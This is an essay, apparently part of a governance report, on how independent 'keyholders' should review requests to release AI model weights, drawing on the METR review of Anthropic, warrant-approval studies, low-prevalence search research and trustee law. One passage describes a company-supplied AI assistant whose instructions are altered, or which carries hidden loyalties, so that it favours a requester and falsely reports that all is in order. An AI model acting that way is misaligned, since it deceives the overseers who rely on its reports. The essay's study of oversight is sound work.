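The nearest thing to shared control in AI so far is a small trial involving Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute), a government body that tests advanced models. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) describes how it worked. The institute wanted to ask a model biology questions without revealing them to Anthropic, and Anthropic wanted to keep the weights from the institute. OpenMined, a non-profit, set up a secure enclave, a protected area of a computer whose contents even the machine's operator can't read. The model and the questions went into the enclave. Anthropic could read the code that would feed the questions to the model, and each side could approve or deny every computation. The evaluation took less than two hours, and the enclave issued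 certificates proving that it had run only code that both sides had approved.

The trial used GPT-2, whose weights OpenAI had published in 2019, and biology questions that were also public, so neither was actually secret. Beers and Toner expect that running the largest models this way will take considerable engineering, but they consider the basic research problems solved.

The trial showed that a company and an outsider can each hold a veto enforced by hardware, and use it without revealing their secrets. It did not test how either side would decide a hard case. Both wanted the evaluation to happen, and they were approving code that a specialist could read line by line, which is much easier to judge than "urgent classified government work". OpenMined's tools might still help a keyholder. She could propose a question about the agency's logs, such as whether anyone outside the list of users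 had logged in, and get the answer without seeing anything else. But in the deployments so far, the company had the right to refuse any question.

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates advanced AI models, has had much deeper access. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, it studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people, and METR interviewed Anthropic's staff about fifteen times and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3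 times.

The access let METR compare what Anthropic told the public with what it had written privately. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic's public risk report in August described the speed-up as "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just under two and added that the true figure might plausibly exceed it. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models was low but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

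Outside evidence can also help the company. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's previous risk report, from February, and found that the company had counted one missing survey answer as a "no". It judged the report's evidence too weak to support the conclusion, and said it would probably have disagreed if it had nothing else to go on. But METR had run its own tests on the model, and it agreed in the end that the risk was very low. A keyholder with her own sources might similarly approve an honest but badly argued request.

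Anthropic still controlled what METR could see and publish. Brinsa writes that Anthropic could decline individual requests. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities midway through the assessment. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could disclose that redactions existed and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It also noted that criticising redactions might affect its future access to companies.

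This is good evidence that outsiders can examine an AI company's secrets for weeks, reach their own conclusions and publish them. But Anthropic did not need METR's approval for anything, so it had less reason to hide facts than a requester who needs a keyholder's vote. METR acknowledged after an earlier review, in 2025, that its methods would not withstand a developer trying to game them. A keyholder has to assume that some requesters will try. She should have a written right to the records she needs, and if the company declines to provide one, she should count that against the request.

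### Expertise

A keyholder who receives all the right records may not understand them. The example request calls for four kinds of knowledge. A computer security expert has to judge whether the agency's logs could be edited. A machine learning specialist can say whether a monitored exemption from a few filters would be enough. A lawyer has to decide whether the agency has the legal power for what it proposes, and a former official might know whom to call at 21:00 and whether the request resembles real government work.

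Few people have all four kinds of knowledge, so a company might choose five keyholders with different backgrounds. If any three of them can release the weights and only one understands security, four of the ten possible groups of three would not include her. Requiring her vote would let her block any release. The company could instead require her written answer to the security questions before anyone votes, and have a deputy write it when she is away.

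Experts also know which evidence to distrust. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff said on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence and estimated that the company's overall progress had sped up by a factor closer to two. A lawyer with no background in the field might have used the larger number in her decision.

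Hastings-Woodhouse's paper has the most developed proposal for putting AI experts in charge of approvals. She imagines that the US government has taken over the development of the most advanced AI, and recommends that Congress create a civilian-led board of technical experts to oversee the project. The board's decisions would be binding. It would have the same access to data centres, information and staff as contractors working on site, and it could require technical teams to report to it. She contrasts this with the Manhattan Project, in which a panel of four physicists advised the committee on atomic policy but had no vote. She also suggests a simple majority for reversible decisions and a supermajority for those that may be irreversible. By that reasoning, releasing a copy of the weights should take at least four of five keyholders.

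She warns against choosing members by their publications in machine learning. A survey of 111 AI experts found that most had not heard of basic concepts in catastrophic risk. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. A keyholder therefore can't easily tell whether a confident expert opinion on that question is a good one.

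The proposal fits keyholders only in part. Hastings-Woodhouse would confine the board as far as possible to technical safety and leave decisions about the strategic use of AI to others, partly to keep the board from becoming too powerful. Her experts could assess whether a guardrail-free model would be safe on the agency's cluster, but their remit would not cover whether the chief executive was telling the truth about why he wanted it there.

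### Hired advisers and AI assistants

Keyholders can hire the expertise they lack. They should choose the advisers themselves, pay them from a budget the chief executive can't cut, and sign the contracts well before any request arrives, since nobody can find and vet a malware specialist between 18:00 and midnight. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. The same rule would suit advisers, but the field is small. During METR's assessment, one team member disclosed that they had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. Keyholders could ask for the same disclosure and a second opinion.

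An AI model could do much of the reading for the keyholder. In a few minutes it could compare the request with every earlier one, search a month of access logs and draft questions for the agency. But if the company supplies the model, the requester may control it. A chief executive making a request, for example, could have someone change the model's instructions so that it treats his requests as routine, or delete some of the documents it searches. A model with one of the hidden loyalties that Forethought fears could favour him without any instruction the keyholder could find.

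She would do better to use a model from another developer, on a computer that the requester's staff don't administer. Sending the company's secrets to a rival's servers would create a new leak, so the practical choice may be a somewhat weaker model with public weights, running on the keyholders' own machine. She should also rely more on answers she can check. For example, if the assistant reports that someone added the cluster to the approved list at 17:30, she can confirm it in the log. She learns little from a report that everything is in order, because a compromised assistant would report the same thing.

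### Secrecy and clearances

Companies often have commercial reasons for secrecy, but these don't justify keeping information from a keyholder who has signed a confidentiality agreement. The chair of a British House of Commons committee asked Anthropic for the unredacted version of METR's report. White (2026), who heads the company's business in the UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December because the missing material was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. She accepted that the redactions made METR's work hard to verify. Byrne (2026), the committee's chair, replied the same day that a case for not publishing something did not rule out showing it to the committee in confidence, and asked for a copy by 11 December. When they accept the role, keyholders need to settle with the company what confidential material they can see, and get the result in writing.

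The company can't waive a government's secrecy rules. In the United States, a person normally needs a security clearance to see classified information, and officials must also decide that the person has a "need to know". The Air Force told Major Hering that he had no need to know. Clearances can take months and are generally open only to citizens, which rules out most foreign keyholders.

If releasing the weights takes three approvals and only two keyholders have clearances, at least one person must approve without seeing the classified facts. So at least three of the five keyholders need clearances, and preferably all five should have them. That gives the government some power over the keyholders, because the executive branch grants clearances and can revoke them. An agency that wanted the weights could try to have the clearance of a keyholder who refuses to approve the release revoked,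 so the scheme should not let the company automatically replace a keyholder who loses her clearance.

The word "classified" on the chief executive's form covers less than it seems to. The company owns the weights, and the keyholders already know they exist. The agency's plans for them may be secret, but much of the surrounding paperwork often isn't. American defence contracts that involve classified work come with a standard form, the DD 254, which is usually unclassified and sets out the required clearance level and where the contractor may do the work. Someone in government should also have authorized the cluster to handle classified material. At 18:15 a keyholder without clearance could ask for the DD 254 and the name of the official who authorized the cluster, and then call that official.

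These documents would show that the agency has a contract and an approved place to run the model, but not that tonight's operation is lawful or needs a model without guardrails. To establish that, an official would have to brief the cleared keyholders in a secure room, which is possible before midnight if the agency really wants the model and the keyholders live nearby. If none of the keyholders has a clearance, they have no way to test the most important part of the request, and under the narrow form of discretion they would have to refuse it.

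## Time, caseload and the rarity of bad requests

Full records and a briefing in a secure room help only if the keyholders have time to use them and still believe that a request could be bad. Both conditions are harder to meet as the number of requests grows. A keyholder who has approved four hundred honest requests has good reason to expect the next one to be honest, and she may stop looking closely without deciding to. The best evidence of this comes from American judges, who review search warrant applications in large numbers, hear only from the police, and are free to refuse.

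### Three minutes per warrant

Police in Utah apply for most search warrants through an electronic system that records when a judge opens and decides each application. De Figueiredo, Hashimoto and Thorley (2025), in *Unwarranted Warrants?*, used those records to study 33,465 applications that nearly 120 judges reviewed between March 2017 and January 2020. The judges approved over 93 percent on first submission and over 98 percent eventually. The median review took three minutes and three seconds, and one in ten took a minute or less.

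A judge is supposed to read the officer's sworn statement and decide whether it shows probable cause before issuing the warrant. The median time for all of this was 2 minutes 50 seconds, long enough for an average adult to read about 670 words, or less than three double-spaced pages. Judges probably read legal papers faster than that, and much of the text is boilerplate. Even allowing for this, the study concludes that judges skimmed or did not finish at least half of the warrants they approved. The time a judge spent on a statement had almost no correlation with its length (0.069, where 1 is a perfect correlation).

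Refusals took a median of 6 minutes 54 seconds. In theory, judges could refuse faster than they approve, since one missing element is enough to refuse an application. The researchers infer that judges expect to approve an application when they open it and slow down only if something looks wrong.

The Utah Judiciary told KSL NewsRadio that the study contained some inaccuracies and had problems with its methods. The researchers concede that nobody knows how long a proper review should take. They also could not read the refused applications, because the state does not keep them for long. However, the recorded times are upper limits, since a judge may open an application and then do something else. The judges were also not all approving blindly. Within one district, some were 15 or 20 percentage points more likely than their colleagues to approve, so a police officer's chance of approval depended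 partly on which judge was on call.

De Figueiredo and colleagues mostly blame the working conditions. The judge on call also handles arrest warrants, protective orders and bail, often late at night. The documents are repetitive, which makes them tempting to skim. The same officers apply week after week, so a judge learns to trust some of them and may not want to damage relations with the rest. Judges seldom learn whether a search found anything. The electronic system also made applying easier, and daily applications rose from about 27 in 2017 to 42 in January 2020.

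Keyholders would face most of this, including the familiar requesters and the convenient software. But some judges were lenient partly because they expected a trial to follow, and no trial follows a release of weights. In a 1970s survey, judges in Virginia reasoned that the police know the facts best and that a trial will sort out the merits, so "the magistrate should generally issue the warrant."

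Even for warrants, a later trial can come too late to prevent harm. In March 2020, police in Louisville, Kentucky, broke down Breonna Taylor's door and shot her dead. The judge who approved the search warrant had reportedly signed five such warrants in twelve minutes. Investigations later showed that officers had lied to get the warrant.

### What an approval rate can't show

Utah's 98 percent approval rate could result from careful review as well as from rubber-stamping. If 999 requests in 1,000 are good, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9 percent of all requests, and a reviewer who never opens the file approves 100 percent. Strict review can also raise the approval rate, because police who expect a judge to read closely have little reason to submit weak applications.

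Journalists often cited the approval rate of more than 99 percent at the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which approved the surveillance of Carter Page. Walton (2013), then the court's presiding judge, told the Senate that this figure counted only final applications. The government normally submits a draft a week before the final application. A court lawyer reads it, calls the Justice Department with questions, and writes an analysis of its weaknesses for the judge. The government may then change the application, or drop it after learning that the judge would refuse it. Over three months in 2013, the court's questions or actions led to substantive changes in 24.4 percent of matters, though Walton admitted that deciding what counted was sometimes a judgment call.

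The court's approval rate depends on whether the count includes drafts and whether a modified application counts as approved. In 2025, the court approved all 250 final applications that included electronic surveillance, according to the U.S. Department of Justice (2026). Including drafts, it received 257 applications for surveillance or physical searches. It granted 157 (61 percent) as proposed, modified 82, denied 15 in part and denied three completely. In 2024, it granted 228 of 308 comparable applications (74 percent) as proposed and denied none completely, according to the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts.

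These changes are good evidence that somebody read the applications, but weaker evidence that the court would catch a dishonest one. A modification may do no more than shorten the surveillance or add a reporting requirement, and the court was already using this process when it approved the Page applications, which contained many errors.

Three other measures would better show whether keyholders are rubber-stamping requests. Review time can expose the worst cases, because a keyholder who approves a forty-page file within a minute can't have read it. A long review time is weaker evidence of careful reading, since the file may have been open while the keyholder was doing something else.

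Reversals are useful only if someone looks for mistakes. De Figueiredo and colleagues cite a study of 7,500 criminal cases in nine counties. Defendants got physical evidence thrown out in 0.69 percent of the cases. The searches may have been sound, or few defendants may have had the means to challenge them. A bad release of weights might have no victim who knows about it, so the company would need an outsider to re-examine a random sample of approvals. The Utah researchers did this on a small scale and found approved warrants that were unconstitutionally vague or rested on uncorroborated evidence.

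The most direct way to test keyholders is to plant bad requests. Someone independent of the requester submits a request with a known flaw, the system blocks any release, and the company sees who approves it. A few tests prove little, because a keyholder who misses a quarter of bad requests would still catch ten in a row about 6 percent of the time. A dishonest executive whose own request is refused could also claim it was a test, so the person who plants the requests should log each one beforehand in a record the executive can't edit.

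### Why people miss what they rarely see

A keyholder may read every page and still miss a bad request because she has almost never seen one. In 2005 the psychologists Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images made to resemble X-rays of luggage. The volunteers missed 7 percent of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30 percent when only one image in a hundred did, because they had got used to answering "no".

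Some of these misses may be accidental wrong answers. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* notes that people who repeatedly answer "no" may start to do so too quickly, and in some experiments searchers caught their own mistakes when they could correct their last answer. A short delay before a keyholder's approval takes effect could give her the same chance to correct a mistake.

But trained professionals also miss rare things at work. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 100 old mammograms, half of them showing cancer, to the normal work of 14 specialists at an American hospital. They spread the images over nine months so that cancer still appeared in only about 1 percent of cases. The specialists missed 30 percent of the added cancers. Later, six of them read all 100 images in a single session, knowing it was an experiment, and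 missed 12 percent. Seven of the 15 cancers missed during normal work were found by all six in that session. The two settings differed in other ways besides the frequency of cancer, but one would expect doctors to try harder when they believed the patients were real.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. People were no worse at telling targets from other things when targets were rare, but they wanted much stronger evidence before saying they had found one. Professionals did not differ significantly from novices. The true effect may be smaller than the average, because the largest effects came from small studies and the researchers couldn't get usable data for more than half of the eligible comparisons.

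Feedback after every answer made the effect larger, probably because nearly all of it confirmed that no target was present. In some tasks where people classified things without feedback, the effect reversed, and they began to count doubtful cases as targets. A keyholder who hears after each release that all went well is getting similar feedback to the first group, and it may be false, since misuse of a private copy might never be discovered. A keyholder who hears nothing might instead grow more suspicious.

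These experiments involve looking for objects in pictures, and nobody has repeated them with requests for model weights. A keyholder's task is different because she reads, asks questions and weighs explanations. But it is usually sensible to demand more evidence for something rare, so there is little reason to expect her to be immune to the effect.

A keyholder may also be worst at spotting the rarest bad requests. *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes a phone game in which players look for 78 kinds of illegal item in luggage. Players found 92 percent of the items that appeared more than 1 percent of the time, but only 27 percent of those that appeared less than 0.15 percent of the time. Keyholders might become good at catching expired forms, which turn up every month, and miss the one chief executive who lies about the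 purpose of a request.

Attempts to solve the problem have mostly disappointed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts by Wolfe and other researchers, including making people slow down and having two people search together. Only bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, helped people find more of the rare ones, but the bursts also increased false alarms. A keyholder could review a dozen invented requests, half of them bad, before each real one, but she would then probably refuse honest people more often.

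### A thousand requests a year

When bad requests are rare, even a skilled keyholder can end up flagging mostly good ones. Suppose she receives 1,000 requests a year, of which one is bad, and she catches 80 percent of bad requests and wrongly flags only 5 percent of good ones. In an average year she will flag about 50 good requests (5 percent of 999) and 0.8 bad ones, so about 1.6 percent of her flags (0.8 out of 50.8) will be correct.

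After five years, the keyholder has probably stopped about 250 honest colleagues and caught four dishonest ones. Each of the 250 had an explanation, and some of them complained. She will feel pressure to flag fewer requests, even if nobody threatens her, and she will have learned from experience that a suspicious detail is usually innocent.

Her time is the other constraint. At three minutes each, 1,000 requests a year take 50 hours, which she could fit around another job. Three minutes may be enough for a procedural keyholder whose software has already compared the fingerprint and serial numbers. A keyholder who judges legitimacy has to question the requester and telephone an agency, so four hours per request is a modest estimate. At that rate, 1,000 requests take 4,000 hours, or about two full-time jobs, and five keyholders who each did this would fill about ten. Keyholders who are given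 50 hours a year each can in practice only check procedure, even if the company tells them to judge legitimacy.

Sending the keyholders fewer requests would help with both problems. Suppose 980 of the 1,000 are routine requests by engineers to work on weights inside the company's own systems, and other controls handle those. The keyholders see only the 20 requests for a copy that would leave those systems, and the bad one is among them. At four hours each, these take 80 hours a year. The same keyholder will flag about one good request a year, and about 46 percent of her flags will be correct. This works only if the bad request is among the 20, and a dishonest requester will try to make his look routine.

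### What five separate reviews are worth

If releasing the weights takes approval from three of five keyholders, one person's mistake need not decide the outcome. Suppose each keyholder misses a bad request 30 percent of the time, as the mammogram readers did, and their errors are independent, so one keyholder's mistake makes another's no more likely. The chance that exactly three miss it is then 10 × 0.3³ × 0.7², or 13.2 percent, where 10 is the number of ways to choose three people from five. Adding the chances that four or all five miss it brings the total chance of approving the bad request to 16.3 percent.

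If all five keyholders rely on the same briefing and it misleads one, it will mislead the others too. The bad request then passes 30 percent of the time, the same as with one keyholder.

Independence does even more to reduce false alarms. If each keyholder wrongly refuses 5 percent of good requests and they judge independently, three of the five will refuse the same good request only about 0.12 percent of the time. In the company with 1,000 requests, they would block about one good request a year instead of 50. About 42 percent of the requests they blocked would be bad, compared with 1.4 percent if all five repeated one briefing.

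Keyholders who never speak to one another can still make the same mistakes, because some bad requests are better disguised than others. Suppose each keyholder misses 10 percent of clumsy bad requests and 50 percent of skilful ones, such as a request from a chief executive with a countersignature and a plausible customer. If bad requests are split evenly between the two kinds, each keyholder still misses 30 percent on average. But the skilful requests now get three approvals half the time, so bad requests as a whole pass about 25 percent of the time, not 16.

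Independence is also hard to maintain in daily work. Many hospitals require two nurses to check certain drugs before giving them to a patient. The second nurse should work out the drug and dose without knowing the first one's answer. Johanna Westbrook and colleagues (2021) watched nurses at an Australian children's hospital give about 5,000 doses, of which roughly 3,500 required a double-check. In more than nine out of ten of those, the first nurse shared information that could steer the second. Only about 1 percent got an independent check. Doses that required a double-check did not have significantly fewer errors than doses that required a single check.

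Nurses made fewer errors when they double-checked without being required to. But the researchers observed normal work at one hospital and did not assign nurses to different methods, so the nurses may have chosen to double-check when something seemed doubtful. Still, a required check can easily lose its value if the second nurse trusts a competent colleague and the first relaxes because someone else will look. Together they may then check less thoroughly than one careful nurse would alone. Three keyholders can fail in the same way if each assumes that the other two have called the agency.

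### Six hours

The surveillance court's lawyers and judges normally have seven days to examine an application. The chief executive has given the keyholders six hours, in the evening, with no staff to write an analysis. De Figueiredo and colleagues cite earlier research, which de Figueiredo co-wrote, in which judges facing a deadline decided faster and appeared to make more mistakes. A later analysis of the same deadline also found that judges decided faster, but its evidence on mistakes was mixed. Neither study examined a deadline set by the person seeking approval.

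A four-hour review has to start by 20:00 to finish by midnight. Suppose two keyholders start on time, a third gets off a plane at 21:30, and the other two can't be reached. All three available keyholders must now approve, which is a stricter requirement than usual. If their errors were independent and each still had a 30 percent error rate, a bad request would pass only 2.7 percent of the time (0.3³). But the third keyholder has only two and a half hours, and the quickest way to catch up is to ask one of the other two for an opinion. If she adopts that opinion, the figure rises to 9 percent. If all three accept the head of security's account, it is 30 percent again.

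Keyholders may want to split the work for the same reason. This is efficient, but if one calls the agency, another checks the cluster, and the third asks engineers whether a monitored exemption would be enough, each approval depends on two checks that the person giving it didn't make. The three could split the routine checks and have two people separately make the most important ones, such as confirming the emergency through the agency's switchboard, where a second call takes ten minutes.

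Keyholders should also each write down a provisional decision, with reasons, before they compare notes. After that, talking helps if they share evidence and not just conclusions. For example, a keyholder can point a colleague to line 40 of the log, which shows that someone added the cluster at 17:30, so that she can check it herself. Telling her only "I've looked at the cluster and it's fine" encourages her to stop checking.

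When three keyholders must approve a request, the third may still have half the file to read shortly before the deadline. If she has found nothing wrong so far, her form should let her say that she hasn't finished her review. If she can only choose "approve" or "refuse", she may approve because she has no wrongdoing to report, and the weights will be transferred even though only two keyholders completed their reviews.

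## Legal duties, liability and protection

A keyholder may approve before she has finished reading the file because she is tired, or because she has weighed the legal risks of each decision. If she refuses, the company could sue her for breach of contract and the loss of a customer. If she approves and somebody uses the model to kill people, the victims' families could sue her for negligence.

The company's lawsuit is much easier to bring than the victims'. The company knows her name, can put a figure on the lost deal and can sue within days. The victims may never learn that a copy existed. Even if they did, they would have to prove that she owed them a duty of care, that she neglected it and that her approval led to the harm, although two other keyholders also approved and somebody else committed the crime. They would probably sue the company first, because it has more money. Law360's *House,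 Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* describes a draft House bill that would make suits against developers easier. A company that lost such a suit might then try to recover some of the money from its keyholders.

An example with invented numbers shows how this imbalance could affect her. Suppose the company sues over 30 percent of wrongful refusals, at a cost to her of $500,000, and victims trace 2 percent of bad releases to her, at a cost of $5 million. Refusing a good request then costs her $150,000 on average, and approving a bad one costs $100,000. If she thinks only of her own money, she should approve unless she is more than 60 percent sure that the request is bad, and very few requests will look that bad. If the company promises never to sue her but victims still can, refusing everything would protect her money best. Removing both risks would leave her no legal reason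 to favour either answer, or to read the file.

Existing legal roles strike this balance in different ways. The table gives the usual American rules.

| Role | Duty | Liability | Right to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Escrow agent** | Follow written instructions exactly. | For departing from them, though contracts often excuse ordinary carelessness. | If a listed condition is unmet. |
| **Directed trustee** | Carry out another person's directions. | For wilful misconduct. | Must refuse if the direction is unauthorised or in the wrong form, or if obeying would be wilful misconduct. |
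| **Bond trustee before default** | Perform the listed duties. | For negligence in those duties, or for relying on certificates in bad faith. | If the paperwork doesn't meet the contract's requirements. |
| **Bond trustee after default** | Use its powers as a prudent person would. | For imprudence. | Decides for itself, within its powers. |
| **Company director** | Make informed, loyal decisions for the company. | For disloyalty, bad faith or gross negligence. | May vote no for any honest business reason. |
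| **Judge** | Apply the law to the case. | No damages for judicial acts. | Must refuse if the legal test isn't met. |

### Following someone else's instructions

An escrow agent holds property for parties who don't fully trust each other. Software companies already deposit source code with such agents, so that customers can get it if the company goes out of business. The agent doesn't have to consider whether the deal is wise, and its contract usually lets it rely on documents that appear genuine. If the parties make conflicting demands, the agent can generally ask a court to decide who is entitled to the property.

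A procedural keyholder could have a similar right. If the chief executive and the board chair sent her opposite instructions, she could withhold her share of the key until a court or an agreed arbitrator ruled. But an escrow agent usually answers to two parties, and neither can change the instructions alone. If the company is the only other party to a keyholder's contract, it can change her instructions without outside consent. Another party, such as an independent foundation, should therefore sign the contract too.

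American states differ on when a trustee is liable for following an improper order. In a directed trust, a trust director makes certain decisions and the trustee, who holds legal title to the property, carries them out. Morley and Sitkoff (2018), who helped draft the Uniform Directed Trust Act, a model law for the states, explain the choices behind it in *Making Directed Trusts Work*. In one of their examples, a director orders the trustee to sell trust property to the director's spouse at a bargain price. Read literally, the statutes in Alaska, Nevada, New Hampshire and South Dakota let the trustee sign the deed without liability, even if the trustee knows the sale is improper. Delaware, Illinois, Texas and Virginia make the trustee liable if signing amounts to wilful or intentional misconduct.

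The drafters chose the stricter rule, partly because they doubted that courts would accept a trustee with no duty. In a 2002 Virginia case, *Rollins v. Branch Banking & Trust*, the court did not hold a directed trustee liable for failing to question a risky concentration of investments, but it did hold the trustee liable for failing to warn the beneficiaries. A judge may likewise find that procedural keyholders have some responsibility, even if the company told them they had none.

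Under the Act, the trustee must refuse a direction that exceeds the director's power or comes in the wrong form, such as a spoken order where the trust requires writing. Otherwise it must take reasonable steps to comply, but it need not judge whether the direction is sensible. A trustee with reasonable doubts about its duty can ask a court for instructions. The drafters left "wilful misconduct" undefined. Delaware law limits the term to intentional wrongdoing that is malicious or aims to defraud or gain an unconscionable advantage, which excludes recklessness.

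Under the *Directed trustee* section of the Revised Code of Washington, one state's version of the rule, a director cannot release a trustee from liability for a breach that involved the trustee's wilful misconduct. Likewise, a chief executive's email promising that nobody will blame the keyholder should not protect a keyholder who commits wilful misconduct.

A keyholder with a directed trustee's duty would have to approve the example request unless she knew it was a pretext. If someone called at 20:00 to say that two engineers had refused to do the work, she would have a suspicion but probably not knowledge. The Act does not require a trustee to monitor the director, so a keyholder on these terms would have a reason not to phone the agency and find out more. The comparison with trustees is also limited because a trust director owes duties to the beneficiaries, who can sue him over a bad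 direction. A chief executive owes duties mainly to the company, so excusing the keyholder would leave strangers harmed by a release worse off than excusing a trustee leaves beneficiaries.

### The bond trustee, whose duty changes on a defined event

A company that sells bonds may owe money to thousands of investors, who can't each monitor it. A bank acts for them as trustee, under a contract called an indenture. Before the Trust Indenture Act of 1939, many indentures excused trustees who did little when a borrower stopped paying. Javidzad (2020) notes that a bond trustee, unlike an ordinary trustee, must also be able to cooperate with the borrower. Keyholders are in a similar position, since they protect outsiders but have to deal with the company every week.

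Until the borrower defaults, the trustee's job is very close to a procedural keyholder's. Under the U.S. Code's *Duties and responsibility of the trustee*, the trustee is liable only for the duties the indenture specifically lists. Unless it acts in bad faith, it may "conclusively rely" on certificates and expert opinions that meet the indenture's requirements, but it must examine them to check that they do. For example, if the borrower wants to sell a factory that secures the bonds, and the indenture requires an engineer's certificate of the factory's value, the trustee checks that a suitable engineer signed the right certificate. It doesn't have to value the factory itself.

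After a default, the trustee must use its powers with the care and skill of a prudent person managing his own affairs. It may have to investigate, hire advisers, seize the factory or sue, and it can no longer excuse inaction by saying that the indenture didn't list the step. But the Act only raises the standard of care, and the powers still come from the indenture. A keyholder whose duty might change in the same way would therefore need a contract that gave her the right to question staff and see logs from the start, even if she rarely used it.

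The Act's rule on mistakes suits a keyholder who judges legitimacy better than any other rule in the table. The trustee isn't liable for an error of judgment that its responsible officers make in good faith, unless it was "negligent in ascertaining the pertinent facts". A keyholder with this protection wouldn't be liable for reaching the wrong conclusion about the chief executive's request if she had called the agency and checked when the cluster joined the approved list, but good faith wouldn't protect her if she had skipped those checks. The indenture can't remove this incentive to check, because the Act forbids any clause that excuses the trustee's own negligence or wilful misconduct beyond the protections the Act lists.

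Other provisions deal with loyalty. The holders of a majority of the bonds, by value, can direct how the trustee uses its powers, and the trustee is protected if it follows their directions in good faith. Bonds that belong to the borrower, or to anyone it controls, don't count towards that majority. By the same logic, the requester and his subordinates should have no vote on how keyholders treat his request. Conflicts of interest that the trustee was allowed to have before a default must also be resolved afterward. Under the U.S. Code's *Eligibility and disqualification of trustee*, the trustee generally has 90 days to end the conflict or resign. If it does neither, an investor who has held bonds for six months can ask a court to remove it. A keyholder facing a midnight deadline doesn't have 90 days, so she has to be free of such conflicts when she takes the job.

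The trustee's duties become heavier when the borrower defaults. This is the arrangement's weak point, because the trustee may not learn of a default and has a reason not to look for one. A missed payment is obvious, but the trustee may depend on the borrower to report a broken promise. The trustee must notify investors within 90 days of the defaults it knows about, but may withhold notice of some if its officers honestly believe that this serves the investors. Mondaq describes the uncertainty when a borrower is visibly failing but hasn't yet defaulted. It cites *Becker v. Bank of New York Mellon* (2016), a federal case suggesting that a trustee might be liable for imprudence even then, depending on the facts, the documents and the governing law.

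If a company wants its keyholders' duty to change in certain circumstances, the trigger should be something a keyholder can see for herself and the requester can't hide. A request for a guardrail-free model meets this test because it is plain from the form, but a quarrel between the chief executive and the board may not, because it may stay secret for weeks. The comparison with a bank is weaker on time and remedies, because a bank has a legal department and often months to act, and a court can compensate investors with money.

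### Directors, judges and the price of immunity

Under the business judgment rule, American courts presume that a company's directors decided honestly, on adequate information and in the company's interest, and won't overturn a decision merely because it turned out badly. Directors may also rely in good faith on reports from officers and from experts chosen with reasonable care.

The best-known case in which directors lost this protection looks a lot like the example request. In September 1980 Jerome Van Gorkom, chief executive of Trans Union, asked its board to approve a sale. The buyer wanted an answer by the next day. The directors listened to Van Gorkom for 20 minutes and approved the sale after about two hours in all, without reading the merger agreement. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985) the Delaware Supreme Court found them grossly negligent. They could not rely on Van Gorkom's presentation,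 because he knew little about the agreement's terms and they had not properly questioned him about how he had arrived at the price. A keyholder could properly rely on a security expert she had chosen, but not on the requester's own briefing.

The decision alarmed directors and their insurers. In 1986 Delaware let companies waive damages against directors for carelessness, though not for disloyalty or bad faith, and most large companies did. Directors still face pressure to be careful because shareholders can vote them out. Nobody votes on keyholders, so a similar waiver would remove more of the pressure on them to read the file.

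Judges have the strongest protection. Nobody can win damages from an American judge for a judicial act, even a malicious one, unless the judge clearly had no jurisdiction. This lets judges rule against powerful people without fear of being sued, and a keyholder facing a chief executive might want the same protection. But in 1971 an Indiana judge, Harold Stump, approved a mother's petition to have her 15-year-old daughter sterilised. He did so the day he received it, without holding a hearing or appointing anyone to speak for the girl, whose family told her she was having her appendix out. She learned the truth after she married, and sued. In *Stump v. Sparkman* (1978) the U.S. Supreme Court held by five votes to three that the judge was immune.

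Full immunity like a judge's would protect even a keyholder who approved a release in three minutes after hearing only one side. Judges usually give reasons, and a higher court can often reverse them, but no appeal can retrieve a copy of the weights. A better standard, borrowed from the rules for bond trustees, would protect a keyholder whichever way she decided, provided she acted in good faith, had no personal stake and made the checks her role required. Those checks would be the prescribed steps for a keyholder who checks procedure, and a reasonable inquiry into authority, purpose, scope and truthfulness for one who judges legitimacy.

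Lawyers could still dispute whether two phone calls were enough to meet that standard. A standard that appears only in a contract also can't bind people who didn't sign it. The company can give up its own right to sue the keyholder, but only legislation could limit victims' right to sue.

### What a judging keyholder needs in writing

A keyholder's contract should state that refusing in good faith, on one of the listed grounds, is not a breach, and that the company gives up any claim against her for lost business. The company's contracts with customers also need to make delivery of weights conditional on the keyholders' approval. Otherwise a refusal could put the company in breach, and the customer might accuse the keyholder of interfering with the deal.

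A keyholder also needs an indemnity, meaning a promise that the company will pay what a court orders her to pay, and a separate promise to pay her lawyers as their bills arrive, because an indemnity alone might repay her only after years of litigation. The indemnity should exclude deliberate wrongdoing and failure to make the required checks, or it would amount to immunity. The company could still pay her lawyers until a court decided whether an exclusion applied, and she would repay the money if one did.

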